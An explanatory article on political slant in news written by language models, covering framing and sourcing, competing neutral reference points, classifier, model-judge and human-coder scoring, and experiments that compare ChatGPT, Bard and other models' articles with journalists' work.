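# Political slant in news articles and headlines written by language models

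## Political slant in news and why models' news writing is tested for it

Political slant is a systematic tilt of a text towards one political side. Journalism scholars have looked for it in newspapers and broadcasts for decades, and computer scientists have more recently begun looking for it in news written by large language models. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. They can turn a few notes into a passable news article within seconds.

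An invented event makes the idea concrete. The council of a town called Millford votes on rents, and two outlets report the vote.

> **Version A.** Millford tenants won protection from soaring rents on Tuesday, when the town council voted 6 to 5 to limit yearly increases to 3%. Rents in the town have climbed 22% in four years. "I can finally plan past next spring," said Dana Pruitt, a nurse who rents a two-room flat. The limit takes effect in January. Applications to build new homes fell last year.

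> **Version B.** A divided Millford council imposed rent controls on property owners on Tuesday, a year after applications to build new homes fell. The measure passed 6 to 5. From January, owners may not raise rents by more than 3% a year. "Nobody will build here now," said Carl Weems, who owns three small apartment blocks. Rents rose 22% over four years.

Both versions give the vote, the limit, the starting date, the rise in rents and the fall in building applications. A fact-checker with the council's minutes and the town's statistics would find no errors in either. But readers will probably think the council solved a problem if they read Version A and caused one if they read Version B.

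Much of the difference lies in framing, the choice of which aspects, causes and values of an event a report puts forward. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which tried to bring scattered uses of the word under one definition, describes it as selection and salience. A writer selects some parts of reality and makes them more noticeable, which promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Version A defines the problem as rising rents and presents the limit as the remedy. Version B opens with the limit as a burden on owners and sets it beside a shortage of new building. Each version mentions the other side's best fact only in its last sentence. Entman lists placement as one means of salience, though leaving the fact out altogether would have slanted each version further.

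Entman illustrates how strongly framing can act with an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1984. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people, but by only 22% when the researchers described it as 400 deaths. The outcomes were identical, and only their description changed. News framing is usually looser and stresses some aspects of an issue over others. *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (Vallejo, Baldwin and Frermann, 2023) calls this emphasis framing, as distinct from the "equivalence framing" of the disease problem.

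Slant also enters through source selection, the choice of people quoted and outlets cited. Version A quotes a tenant, and Version B quotes a landlord. Neither quotation is false, and neither would stand out in an article that included both. The News Literacy Project (2024), a US organisation that teaches people to judge news, lists both sourcing and framing as forms of bias in news coverage.

The remaining channel for slant is wording. "Won protection" and "imposed controls" can describe the same vote. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) measured the slant of US newspapers by wording alone, based on whether a paper's language was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. A computer can make this comparison across thousands of articles, but the measure would miss the choice between the nurse and the landlord if both used neutral words.

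Slant differs from factual error. If Version A had reported the vote as 9 to 2, that would have been an error anyone could check. The two can coincide: an article in which Carl Weems welcomes the limit gets a fact wrong and also slants the story. Slant also differs from open advocacy, such as an editorial that calls on voters to remove the council. *NewsSlant*, a paper on moral language in political news, cites earlier research finding that outlets seldom back a party outright and instead criticise one side more than the other. That is harder to spot than an endorsement because no single sentence reveals it.

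Not every frame is politically slanted. A report can treat a flood as an engineering failure without helping any party. Vallejo and her co-authors describe framing and political bias as overlapping, though each can occur without the other. They illustrate the overlap with two real articles on the Respect for Marriage Act, the US law on same-sex marriage. The left-leaning article led with a cheerful wedding picture and stressed support for the bill, while the right-leaning one stressed disputes in both its picture and its text. The contrast is clear only when the two articles are read side by side. Of the 63 papers on framing and media bias that Vallejo's team reviewed, only one compared several texts about the same event, and the rest judged texts one at a time.

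The definition also requires slant to be systematic. One article that quotes only a tenant may reflect who was available that day, but a hundred articles on rent that quote only tenants show a tilt. The definition does not specify a cause. Entman (2010), in *Media framing biases and political power*, studied coverage of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for US vice-president in 2008, and found that its slant shifted during the campaign as events, newsroom habits and the skill of competing politicians changed. He concluded that unbalanced news does not come from journalists' own ideologies, which are presumably stable. Similarly, slant in an article written by a language model is a property of the article, and by itself doesn't show whether the model has anything like a political view.

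### Neutral compared with what

A text's slant is its distance from some neutral point. Researchers have to choose that point, and they have chosen at least four different ones.

One reference point for measuring slant is a country's political centre, but where that centre falls depends on how the scale is built. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) placed language models on a scale derived from the seating order of the German parliament, the Bundestag. It gave five parties evenly spaced values: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. Zero therefore falls on the Greens, whom the paper describes as centre-left. The real Bundestag comes out well to the right of zero, so a model whose answers mirrored the elected parliament would count as right-leaning. The scale can still be used to compare one model with another, but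 a model that is left of centre on it is not necessarily left of the average German voter. A US scale would put the centre somewhere else.

A second option is to use journalists' published articles as the standard. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, paired every generated article with a human article on the same story and measured only the difference in slant between them. This avoids having to decide where the political centre lies, but a score of zero means only that the generated article is as slanted as the original, which may itself be slanted.

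Equal space for each side is the most intuitive standard and the easiest to measure. The 2008 US presidential campaign exposed a weakness in it, when the Pew research organisation counted positive and negative stories about the two candidates. The Week's *The media and bias* reported that John Riley, a journalist at Newsday, objected that such a count cannot show whether an imbalance was deserved. If one candidate runs a bad campaign, accurate coverage of it will be mostly negative.

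Riley's objection leads to the last standard, the weight of evidence, under which a fair report gives each claim as much space as the evidence for it warrants. The News Literacy Project uses the term "neutrality bias" for coverage that misrepresents the facts by trying too hard to look unbiased. If nearly every study of rent limits reached the same conclusion, a Millford report that gave equal space to an economist from each side would mislead its readers. But on many political questions the evidence is thin or the dispute is about values, and in those cases this standard can't determine what is fair.

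Entman argued in 1993 that journalists can follow every convention of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. His example was the US debate before the Gulf War of 1991. News reports presented two options, war soon or sanctions first with war probably to follow. They barely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because no prominent politician argued for it. The reports were balanced between the two options they presented, but they favoured both over negotiation by giving it so little coverage.

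Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, applied this argument to testing language models. They cite a later article by Entman to argue that "both-sides framing" can serve particular interests, so they treat neutral as a third class of political bias alongside left and right, where most researchers would treat it as the absence of bias. Vallejo and colleagues go further and call perfect neutrality "neither realistic nor desirable". They consider bias a problem when it is systematic and readers do not know about it. A claim that a model's news leans left therefore depends on what the news is compared with, and two studies can disagree about a model without either being mistaken.

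Many studies take their reference point from an outlet rating, a label that a rating service gives to a news outlet, instead of setting their own. Researchers most often use AllSides, a website that sorts outlets into left, lean left, centre, lean right and right. Its ratings make large studies easier because thousands of articles can take the label of the outlet that published them. The two marriage-law articles got their far-left and far-right labels this way. However, this method also labels a plain weather report as right-wing if it comes from a right-wing paper. AllSides reduces this problem by having experts label some individual articles. Most of the large collections of labelled news are in English and focus on the United States, so their "centre" is usually an American one, and a classifier trained on them learns that centre too.

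### Asking a model for its opinions

Before researchers tested models' news writing for political slant, they mostly tested models' answers to opinion questions. The results depend on the kind of model tested. Developers first train a model only to continue text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing a page of homework. Developers then train the model further to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in public chatbots.

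To get an article from a base model, Trhlik and Stenetorp had to write the opening of a document that announced a news article and let the model continue it. They told the instruction-tuned models to write one. Their nine models included three pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families. Such pairs help to show whether a slant is already there after the initial training or appears during instruction tuning.

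A model's stated opinions are its answers to direct political questions. The best-known test of stated opinions is the Political Compass, a web questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they agree with a series of propositions. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian.

Voting-advice questionnaires tie the answers to real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education issues before each major election, compares a user's reactions to a list of statements with the official positions of the parties. Exler and colleagues put the 38 statements of the 2025 edition to open models released between 2023 and early 2025, and asked for "yes", "neutral" or "no". They coded these answers as 0, 1 and 2 and computed the agreement between a party *p* and a model *l* as

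Alignment(*p*, *l*) = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − ½ |*A* − *B*|]

where *A* is the party's answer to a statement, *B* is the model's answer, and the sum runs over all *N* statements. The same answer earns one point, an answer one step away earns half a point, and the opposite answer earns nothing. A model that matched a party on 20 statements, stood one step away on 10 and contradicted it on 8 would score 25 out of 38, or about 66%. "Neutral" has no special standing in this arithmetic. It raises the score of whichever parties also answered "neutral" and moves the model half a point closer to both camps on the rest, and Exler and colleagues caution that neutral answers tend to match particular parties and do not indicate a centrist position.

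A forced choice removes the middle answer. Yoo and Shin gave each of seven models a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic and required it to pick one. They worded the request in three ways, asking which statement the model agreed with, which was more persuasive and which it would vote for. They also randomised the order of the statements, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Each model made 1,116 choices, 36 on each of 31 topics. The results are easy to report as percentages, but a faint preference, if it is steady, produces the same answers as a strong one, and a model with no preference still has to choose.

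### From questionnaires to news text

Tests of these kinds have often placed models to the left of centre. The implications for journalism are less clear, because newsrooms and readers use the text models write, not their answers to the Political Compass. Trhlik and Stenetorp's main complaint about earlier research is that its methods were "detached" from the bias in what models generate. Yoo and Shin object that multiple-choice formats allow too narrow a range of responses to catch the subtler forms of slant. A questionnaire involves no headline, no choice of whom to quote and no ordering of facts, so it lacks two of the three channels in the Millford example. Exler and colleagues, who did use a questionnaire, similarly grant that people who bring politics to a model may mostly want a summary or a list of arguments, where a leaning would show in skewed information or framing rather than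 in a declared opinion.

Newsrooms already use these systems. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* draws on a survey of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals*, 56% of them used AI for work at least once a week. Press Gazette, a trade publication, reported from the same survey that transcription was the most common task, that about a quarter used AI for jobs such as story research, summaries and headlines, and that 15% had it write the first draft of an article. A model's framing could reach print through headlines and first drafts if an editor does not change it, and people who ask a chatbot for the news see its framing without any editor reviewing it first.

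Some evidence also suggests that small differences of this kind affect readers. *Investigating the impact of media bias on news readers*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector project, describes an experiment in which Tohidi and Haider had language models write several versions of a news article from one set of facts. The versions differed in which facts they included or how they framed them. Participants read one version, assigned at random, and answered questions about the topic. Reading a slightly biased version just once shifted their perceptions, and negative versions had more effect than positive ones. Because the researchers had the models slant the articles deliberately, the experiment doesn't show whether models produce slanted text when nobody asks for it.

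Research in this field addresses two questions. The first is whether a model's text favours a political side when it receives an ordinary request for a news article, a headline or an event report. The second is whether any such slant matches the opinions the model states when asked. A model could pick the left-wing statement nearly every time in a forced choice and still write even-handed news, because it has learned to imitate the conventions of news writing. It could also give centrist answers to a questionnaire but quote only the landlord in an article about a rent dispute.

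## How slant is scored: trained classifiers, model judges and human coders

To measure whether a model's articles lean to one side, researchers give each article a label or a number. Studies that cover thousands of articles mostly use software for this. A media-bias classifier is a model trained on news that already has political labels. A model judge is a general language model, the same kind of system that writes the articles, prompted to rate a text. Human coders read articles and apply written rules, usually to a small sample that is used to check the software. These methods can produce different scores for the same article, so two studies may disagree about generated news only because they scored it differently.

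### Trained classifiers

A classifier needs labelled examples. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) compiled about 35,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right in line with AllSides. The labels apply to individual articles rather than whole outlets, and researchers still use the collection.

During training, the classifier assigns a probability to each of the three labels for an article. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier slightly so that it would give the correct label a higher probability next time. After many rounds, the researcher runs the classifier on new articles.

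Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.55 to left, 0.30 to centre and 0.15 to right for Version A of the Millford report, which opened with tenants winning protection. The researcher can keep the most likely label, left, or subtract the probability of left from that of right to get a score of −0.40. The score keeps more information than the label but is easy to misread. The probabilities measure the classifier's confidence in each label, so a mildly slanted article full of phrases typical of one side can score further from zero than a strongly slanted article in unusual language. Two articles can also both score zero when the classifier rates one as very likely to be centre (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and the other as very unlikely to be (0.45, 0.10, 0.45).

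Many classifiers can't process a whole article at once. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a ready-made political classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifier takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers split each article into overlapping windows of that length, classified each one, and gave the article the most common label. News reports put the most important information first, but this method gives the closing paragraphs as much weight as the opening. A long report could open like Version B, with the burden on property owners, and still be labelled centre if the rest described the council's procedures.

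A more serious danger is that the classifier learns something other than slant. If most of the right-labelled training articles come from a handful of outlets, the classifier can predict the label from those outlets' habits, such as how they write dates or introduce quotations, without learning anything political. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists this "source confounding" among the field's known difficulties. High accuracy on new articles from the same outlets doesn't rule it out, because those articles share the same habits. Researchers can detect the problem by testing the classifier on outlets left out of the training data.

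Topic can mislead a classifier in the same way. If right-labelled outlets write more about immigration, the word "border" becomes evidence of a right-wing slant, whatever the article says about it. To address this, *POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model on more than 3.6 million political news articles, using exercises that compare how outlets of different ideologies covered the same story. Because those articles share a topic, the model can't use topic to tell them apart. It beat earlier models at predicting ideology and detecting stance, and did especially well on long or formal texts, which suits news. It's less clear that the method deals with house style. Two outlets' reports of the same council vote differ in house style as well as slant, and comparing the reports doesn't separate the two.

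### Model judges

A model judge needs no labelled collection. The researcher writes a prompt, adds the article and records the answer. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) print their full prompt, in which they instruct the model to rely only on evidence in the text, not to infer a leaning from the topic alone, to choose the midpoint when the evidence is missing or mixed, and to return a single number. Other researchers add a few labelled examples, a method called few-shot prompting. Recent models can read a whole article at once, and a researcher can change the definition of slant by editing a sentence in the prompt.

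Kennedy and colleagues tested how well model judges reproduce the AllSides labels. They drew 12,000 articles from the collection by Baly and colleagues, a third with each label, and had nine models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 label each article from its headline and text. Random guessing would get a third right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48% correct, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%. Grok 4 got 42.9%, Llama 3.1 8B got 40.8%, and Ministral 3 14B got 33.5%.

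All the commercial models labelled too many articles as centre, and so did most of the open ones, to a lesser extent. Llama 3.1 was the exception, but the paper's description of its errors is contradictory: it attributes a left-wing bias to the model but places its labels to the right of the reference. Kennedy and colleagues call the drift to the centre "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training may make models favour cautious, centrist language, though they did not test this. Some of the "errors" may instead be fair readings of the text, if many articles labelled left or right contain little slant. The researchers could not confirm that their prompt matched the guidance behind the AllSides labels, and they treat those labels as a practical reference rather than the truth.

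The same study tested whether a model's labelling is related to how it frames its own writing. Each model summarised 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled all the summaries, including its own. When a label did not match the instruction, it was usually centre, so the drift towards the centre appeared in both tasks. The four most accurate labellers were also the four models whose right-wing summaries Gemini most often labelled right, though not in the same order. Grok 4 ranked fourth at labelling, but Gemini labelled 95% of its left-wing summaries left and 83% of its right-wing summaries right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best labeller, the figures were about 85% and 61%. For Qwen 3 14B, they were 12% and 7%.

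Gemini's label matched the original article's AllSides label for at most 44% of the faithful summaries. This is weak evidence that summarising removed much of the slant, because Gemini matched the AllSides label for only about 47% of the full articles in the first test. Summaries that kept the slant perfectly would therefore have scored little better.

Model judges can also confuse topic with slant. *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool behind the University of Pennsylvania project of the same name, which uses GPT-4o to label articles from ten news publishers on a five-step scale from Democrat to Republican. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its labels, they found that it associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. They don't report how often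 this happened, so it's unclear how much it affects the tool's results.

Their definition may contribute to the problem. It describes lean as how far an article aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of either party, and even a perfectly balanced report on border crossings deals with a Republican concern. Wang and colleagues respond that the difference between labels on articles about the same event is still informative. In the Millford case, a judge that linked rent to Democrats might score both versions further left, but the gap between them could remain.

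### How the choice of instrument changes the result

Even with one judge and one text, the label can depend on the rating scale. Jo and colleagues had five models from 2026 (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) score 1,700 sentences from US news on 16 different scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some allowed decimals and some did not, and half were centred on zero while the others had no negative numbers. To compare them, the researchers converted a score *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* into

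*z* = (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

and counted values below 1/3 as left, values above 2/3 as right and the rest as centre. Suppose a judge gives a sentence −1 on a scale from −2 to 2. Then *z* is 0.25, and the sentence counts as left. If the judge gives it −1 again on a scale from −5 to 5, *z* is 0.4 and the sentence counts as centre.

Changing one feature of the scale moved 13% to 15% of the sentences into a different category on average. The labels were no more consistent with a detailed rubric that had the model first score party cues, economic policy and several other dimensions. A study that reports a shift of a few percentage points should therefore show that the shift appears on at least one other scale, as Jo and colleagues recommend.

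They also compared the scores with labels for the outlets that published the sentences. The models put 44% to 67% of the sentences in the center, depending on the scale, whereas only 19% came from center-rated outlets. This resembles center-collapse but is weak evidence of error, because the labels describe outlets, and a single sentence from a partisan outlet may have no political content.

Switching instruments has a larger effect. Chandra and colleagues applied their BERT classifier and two model judges from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles. The articles were published from 2020 to 2024 and covered Russia and Ukraine or Israel and the Palestinians. The researchers deliberately gave the judges no definition of left, right or centre. The table shows the share of articles labelled right minus the share labelled left, calculated from their figures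 for Israel and the Palestinians before and after the war began in October 2023.

| Instrument | BBC, before | BBC, during | Guardian, before | Guardian, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | +0.21 | +0.35 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.28 |

The Guardian's wartime coverage leans slightly right on the BERT classifier's labels and far left on DeepSeek's. But the Guardian scores to the left of the BBC on all three instruments, with a wartime gap of 0.21 to 0.25. The ranking of the two outlets therefore looks much more reliable than the position of either.

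The instruments disagreed, however, about how the outlets changed once the war began. The BERT classifier scored both as moving right, while both judges scored them as moving left. Comparing two periods removes an instrument's bias only if the bias affects both periods equally. The start of a war changes what articles are about, and that may have affected the scores. Chandra and colleagues had no human labels to check against, so their study can't show which instrument was most accurate, or whether left and right are useful categories for war reporting.

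### Human coders

Human judgement seems the natural way to settle such disagreements. In a typical study, researchers write a coding guide that explains what counts as left, centre or right, and train several coders to use it. The coders label the same articles independently, and the researchers measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two coders who both label nearly everything as centre will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

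κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of articles on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders agree on 70 of 100 articles, and each labels 60 as centre, 20 as left and 20 as right. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.44. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

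Kappa can also measure agreement between a judge and a set of reference labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of only 0.22. Kennedy and colleagues also calculated kappa between pairs of models. The commercial models other than DeepSeek V3.2 largely agreed with each other, but none agreed much with AllSides. Judges can evidently share readings that differ from the reference, so a panel of similar judges gives less assurance than its size suggests.

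People can share errors too, most obviously when they share political views. Wang and colleagues note that readers tend to treat their own opinions as the truth and to see bias in whatever departs from them. Two coders who both rent their homes might agree that Version A is neutral, and their kappa would be high even if both were wrong. Recruiting coders from both sides and reporting each side's labels separately would help to reveal this. *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021) provides a dataset that includes the coders' characteristics, so that other researchers can look for such patterns. Ten US crowdworkers rated each sentence in it, though for biased language and opinion rather than left or right slant. The public seems to care about this too. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 150 news consumers about their tool, one of the most frequent requests was for the political leanings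 of the team that built it.

Coders with opposite politics can still agree simply because they follow the same flawed coding guide. If a guide counted an article as left whenever it opened with someone struggling with high prices, coders would rarely disagree, but they would also label as left a routine inflation report that happened to begin with a shopper. Kappa would not detect the error, because it measures how consistently coders apply a rule, and a model that matched their labels would have learned the same bad rule. To test whether a score is valid, researchers need other evidence, such as whether it changes when they alter only the slant of a text and stays the same when they alter only the topic.

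*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence than most studies that its model's scores are valid. GPT-4o scored US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The paper reports high agreement with trained human coders and similar results from four other models with differing political leanings. Eight features of the language, including negative sentiment towards each party, support for its views and inflammatory wording, explained 73% of the variation in scores, which makes it less likely that the scores simply follow the topic.

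The GPT-4o scores still conflict with an earlier measure, which used the campaign donations of on-air guests. By that measure, Fox News, CNN and MSNBC all moved to the right after the 2016 election, whereas in the GPT-4o scores Fox moved right and the other two moved left. Both measures may be right, because guests' donations capture source selection and the GPT-4o scores capture what people say on air. Coders who judged only a programme's language would not have detected a change in its guest list, even if they agreed perfectly.

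Some projects give people a smaller role. In the Media Bias Detector, human reviewers judge whether the labels GPT-4o has assigned are sound. Wang and colleagues chose this method because even reasonable people often disagree when they label whole articles independently. Reviewers should catch obvious errors, but one who would have chosen "neutral" may still approve "neutral leaning Democrat". A high approval rate is therefore weaker evidence that the labels are accurate than the same rate of independent agreement would be.

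### Scoring machine-written text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from news that people wrote. Articles by language models differ in style and lack the habits of any particular outlet, but a classifier has to place them using patterns from the outlets it was trained on. If a model's prose resembles the agency reports among the centre examples, its articles could score as centre even when their content is slanted. This is a serious problem when a researcher compares generated articles with human ones, and less of one when comparing two models that write alike. Pairing articles on the same story, as Trhlik and Stenetorp did, removes the effect of topic but not any effect of machine style.

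Model judges depend less than trained classifiers on one collection of labelled news, and the summaries in *Left, Right, or Center?* suggest that judges can recognise deliberate slant in machine-written text. The slant in an ordinary generated article is likely to be much fainter. Because judges overuse the centre label, many centre labels are weak evidence that a model writes neutrally. A consistent lean in one direction is more informative, unless the topic explains it. Researchers also need to consider whether the judge can see an outlet's name and whether it wrote some of the articles it rates.

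Human coders can apply a guide to text from any source, and they can record details that a single score leaves out, such as who gets quoted first. They should not know which articles a machine wrote, since their opinions of AI could influence the coding. The work is slow, so samples are small and may miss a tilt of a few percentage points. Trained coders also read more closely than most people do, so their labels don't show what an ordinary reader would notice.

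All three instruments can miss the omission of a fact if they are given only the finished article. If Version A had left out the fall in building applications, nothing in the text would show a coder or a model that it was missing. Omissions are easier to study in generated news, because a researcher can give a model the same facts that a journalist had and compare what each used.

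## Experiments that compare generated articles with real journalism

Rating services such as AllSides place newspapers on the left or the right, and could in principle do the same for a newspaper written entirely by a language model. In *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media*, España-Bonet (2023) tried to find out where a newspaper written by ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, would fall. The versions she tested are no longer available, so her results are now mainly of historical interest. They show how much a newspaper's placement can depend on the language, the month and the classifier.

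### ChatGPT and Bard as newspapers

España-Bonet gathered articles from 47 US, 12 German and 38 Spanish newspapers and labelled each article left or right according to its newspaper's rating. She left out topics that are seldom political, such as sport, and removed headers and footers that would have let a classifier recognise the newspaper. She then trained one classifier for each language and a multilingual classifier on all three, and also used the multilingual one for Catalan.

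She produced the machine-written newspaper by asking the chatbots for a newspaper article on each of 101 subjects, among them housing prices, abortion, tobacco and Barack Obama. The request did not mention a political side. She repeated it with versions of ChatGPT from February, March, May and August 2023, all based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with Bard in August. Only the last two ChatGPT versions covered all four languages.

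The table shows the percentage of articles that the classifier labelled left; it labelled the rest right. The top two rows are real newspapers that she kept out of the training data. The August rows show the first of two runs, which produced similar results.

| Articles | English, English classifier | English, multilingual classifier | Spanish, Spanish classifier | Spanish, multilingual classifier | Catalan, multilingual classifier |
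|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-rated newspaper | 82 | 81 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Right-rated newspaper | 11 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, February | 75 | 93 | 65 | 53 | – |
| ChatGPT, May | 26 | 40 | 25 | 26 | 71 |
| ChatGPT, August | 54 | 85 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Bard, August | 57 | 75 | 74 | 35 | 66 |

ChatGPT scored close to the left-rated newspaper on the English classifier in February and much closer to the right-rated one in May. With 101 articles, most of these percentages are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the drop from 75% to 26% is too large to be due to chance. But the May version's Catalan articles were still mostly classified as left-leaning. España-Bonet concluded that ChatGPT's political orientation changed over time and differed between languages, and that the August version was the most neutral.

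It's less clear that the politics of the text caused the swing in May. The May articles were much longer than the earlier ones, but length alone probably didn't push them to the right. España-Bonet checked the English training data and found that right-wing articles outnumbered left-wing ones at both the February and the May length. But the May articles also followed a template with blanks for the author's name, the date and the city, and her check doesn't rule out an effect of that format.

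The August result depends heavily on the classifier. The English classifier labelled 54% of ChatGPT's English articles left and the multilingual one labelled 85% left, although both had sorted the two real newspapers well. In Spanish, the share labelled left was 50% for ChatGPT and only 55% for the left-rated newspaper, so the ChatGPT figure is weak evidence of neutrality. The German classifier labelled 96% to 100% of ChatGPT's German articles left, but it also labelled 71% of the articles in a right-wing German newspaper left. España-Bonet attributes that failure to the small number of German newspapers in the training data.

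All of these classifiers also had to choose between left and right. España-Bonet acknowledges that she did not consider that an article could be unbiased. A result of 50% could come from a hundred balanced articles that the classifier sorted almost at random, or from fifty left-wing polemics and fifty right-wing ones. She also did not have a human article on each subject for comparison. If the classifier would also label most journalists' articles about abortion as left, a chatbot's article with that label may be typical of the press.

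### One human article for every generated one

Trhlik and Stenetorp designed their experiment to make the missing comparison between generated articles and real journalism. They started with NEWSROOM, a collection of 1.3 million articles from 38 sources in which each article has a summary written by a journalist or editor. This let them give a model only the summary, have it write the article, and compare the result with the journalist's article.

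They used topic classifiers to find articles in seven categories: politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and sport. Sport served as a control because they expected it to show little political slant. They dropped summaries that were longer than 500 characters or represented their articles poorly. They then took the 300 articles with the longest remaining summaries in each category, 2,100 in total.

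Nine models then wrote three articles from each of the 2,100 summaries, one for each of three prompts, for a total of 56,700 articles. In the prompt that specified no political leaning, the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models to "Write a 250 words long body of a news article" with the given summary, without repeating it. For the other two prompts, they added "left-wing" or "right-wing" before "news article". The base models received similar wording to continue.

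The three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models were Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The other models were GPT-2 (a base model from 2019) and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in versions from June and November 2023. The researchers regenerated text that was very short, repetitive or full of stray code, or that contained a warning message.

To score the articles, they trained two classifiers, RoBERTa-large and POLITICS, on articles labelled in line with AllSides and on German news translated into English. On test articles, POLITICS labelled too many as left and RoBERTa too many as right. The average of the two was the least biased, so the researchers used that. For each article they calculated

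alignment = P(right) − P(left)

where P(right) and P(left) are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each side. The bias shift is then

bias shift = alignment of the generated article − alignment of the human article

A negative shift means that the generated article scores further left than the journalist's, and a positive one that it scores further right.

Suppose a journalist writes a plain report on the Millford rent vote, and one classifier gives it probabilities of 0.30 for left, 0.45 for centre and 0.25 for right. Its alignment is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05. A model then writes an article from the summary, and the same classifier gives it 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, for an alignment of −0.30. The bias shift is −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25. If the shift is −0.15 with the other classifier, the average is −0.20.

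The subtraction removes some of the classifier's errors. If the classifier scores every article about rent 0.10 too far left, the error affects both alignments and cancels out. The pairing also gives all nine models the same starting stories, so no model can look left-leaning just because it wrote more articles on LGBT issues.

### A leftward shift can end at the centre

The bias shift measures how far the model's article moves from the human original, so the shift alone doesn't show which way the model's article leans. Suppose the human original is Version B of the Millford report, which opened with a divided council imposing rent controls on owners. A classifier gives it 0.10 for left, 0.30 for centre and 0.60 for right, an alignment of +0.50. The model's article gives tenants and owners equal space and gets 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, an alignment of 0. The bias shift is −0.50, twice what that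 classifier found in the previous example, but the model's article is neutral. If the model's article had scored +0.20, the shift would have been −0.30 and the article would still have leaned right.

A model's average shift is the average alignment of its articles minus the average alignment of the human ones. If the 2,100 originals averaged +0.10, a model that wrote neutral articles would have an average shift of −0.10. Trhlik and Stenetorp report the shifts but not the average alignment of the originals, so a leftward shift in their results doesn't by itself show that the generated articles lean left.

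Comparisons between models don't have this problem. Every model worked from the same originals, so the originals' average alignment cancels out when one model's shift is subtracted from another's. If GPT-4 shifted further left than Llama 2, then GPT-4's articles scored to the left of Llama 2's on average, whatever the alignment of the originals.

Stories from Fox News and the New York Daily News, which AllSides rates on opposite sides of the political spectrum, had similar shifts. This suggests that the models did more than pull every story to the centre, which would have moved Fox stories left and Daily News stories right. The evidence is limited, however, because the ratings describe outlets, and the sampled articles from these two may not have differed much in slant. The researchers published the text and alignment of every human and generated article, so others can check where the generated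 articles ended up.

### What the nine models wrote

The models' articles shifted left on average with all three prompts, including the one that mentioned no political leaning. GPT-4 shifted furthest left, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Mistral Chat also shifted clearly left. The paper gives the sizes of these shifts only in charts.

The base models wrote articles only slightly to the left of the human ones. Three of these models had instruction-tuned versions, so this looks like evidence that the slant appears during instruction tuning. Trhlik and Stenetorp suggest that the models may pick up the writing style of the texts used in that training. But instruction tuning doesn't always produce a large shift, since Gemma Instruct wrote mostly unslanted articles whichever prompt it received.

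The base models did not respond consistently to the words "left-wing" and "right-wing", which suggests that they often failed to follow the prompt at all. This may also explain why they scored close to the originals. In one example from the paper, the summary described US Army recruiters who hid applicants' police records and medical histories to meet quotas. Llama 2 turned this into a report by a CBS News anchor, with invented statistics, and then drifted into a blogger's apology for posting little because of two weddings and a broken internet connection. Such text may get a middling score because it has no consistent point of view.

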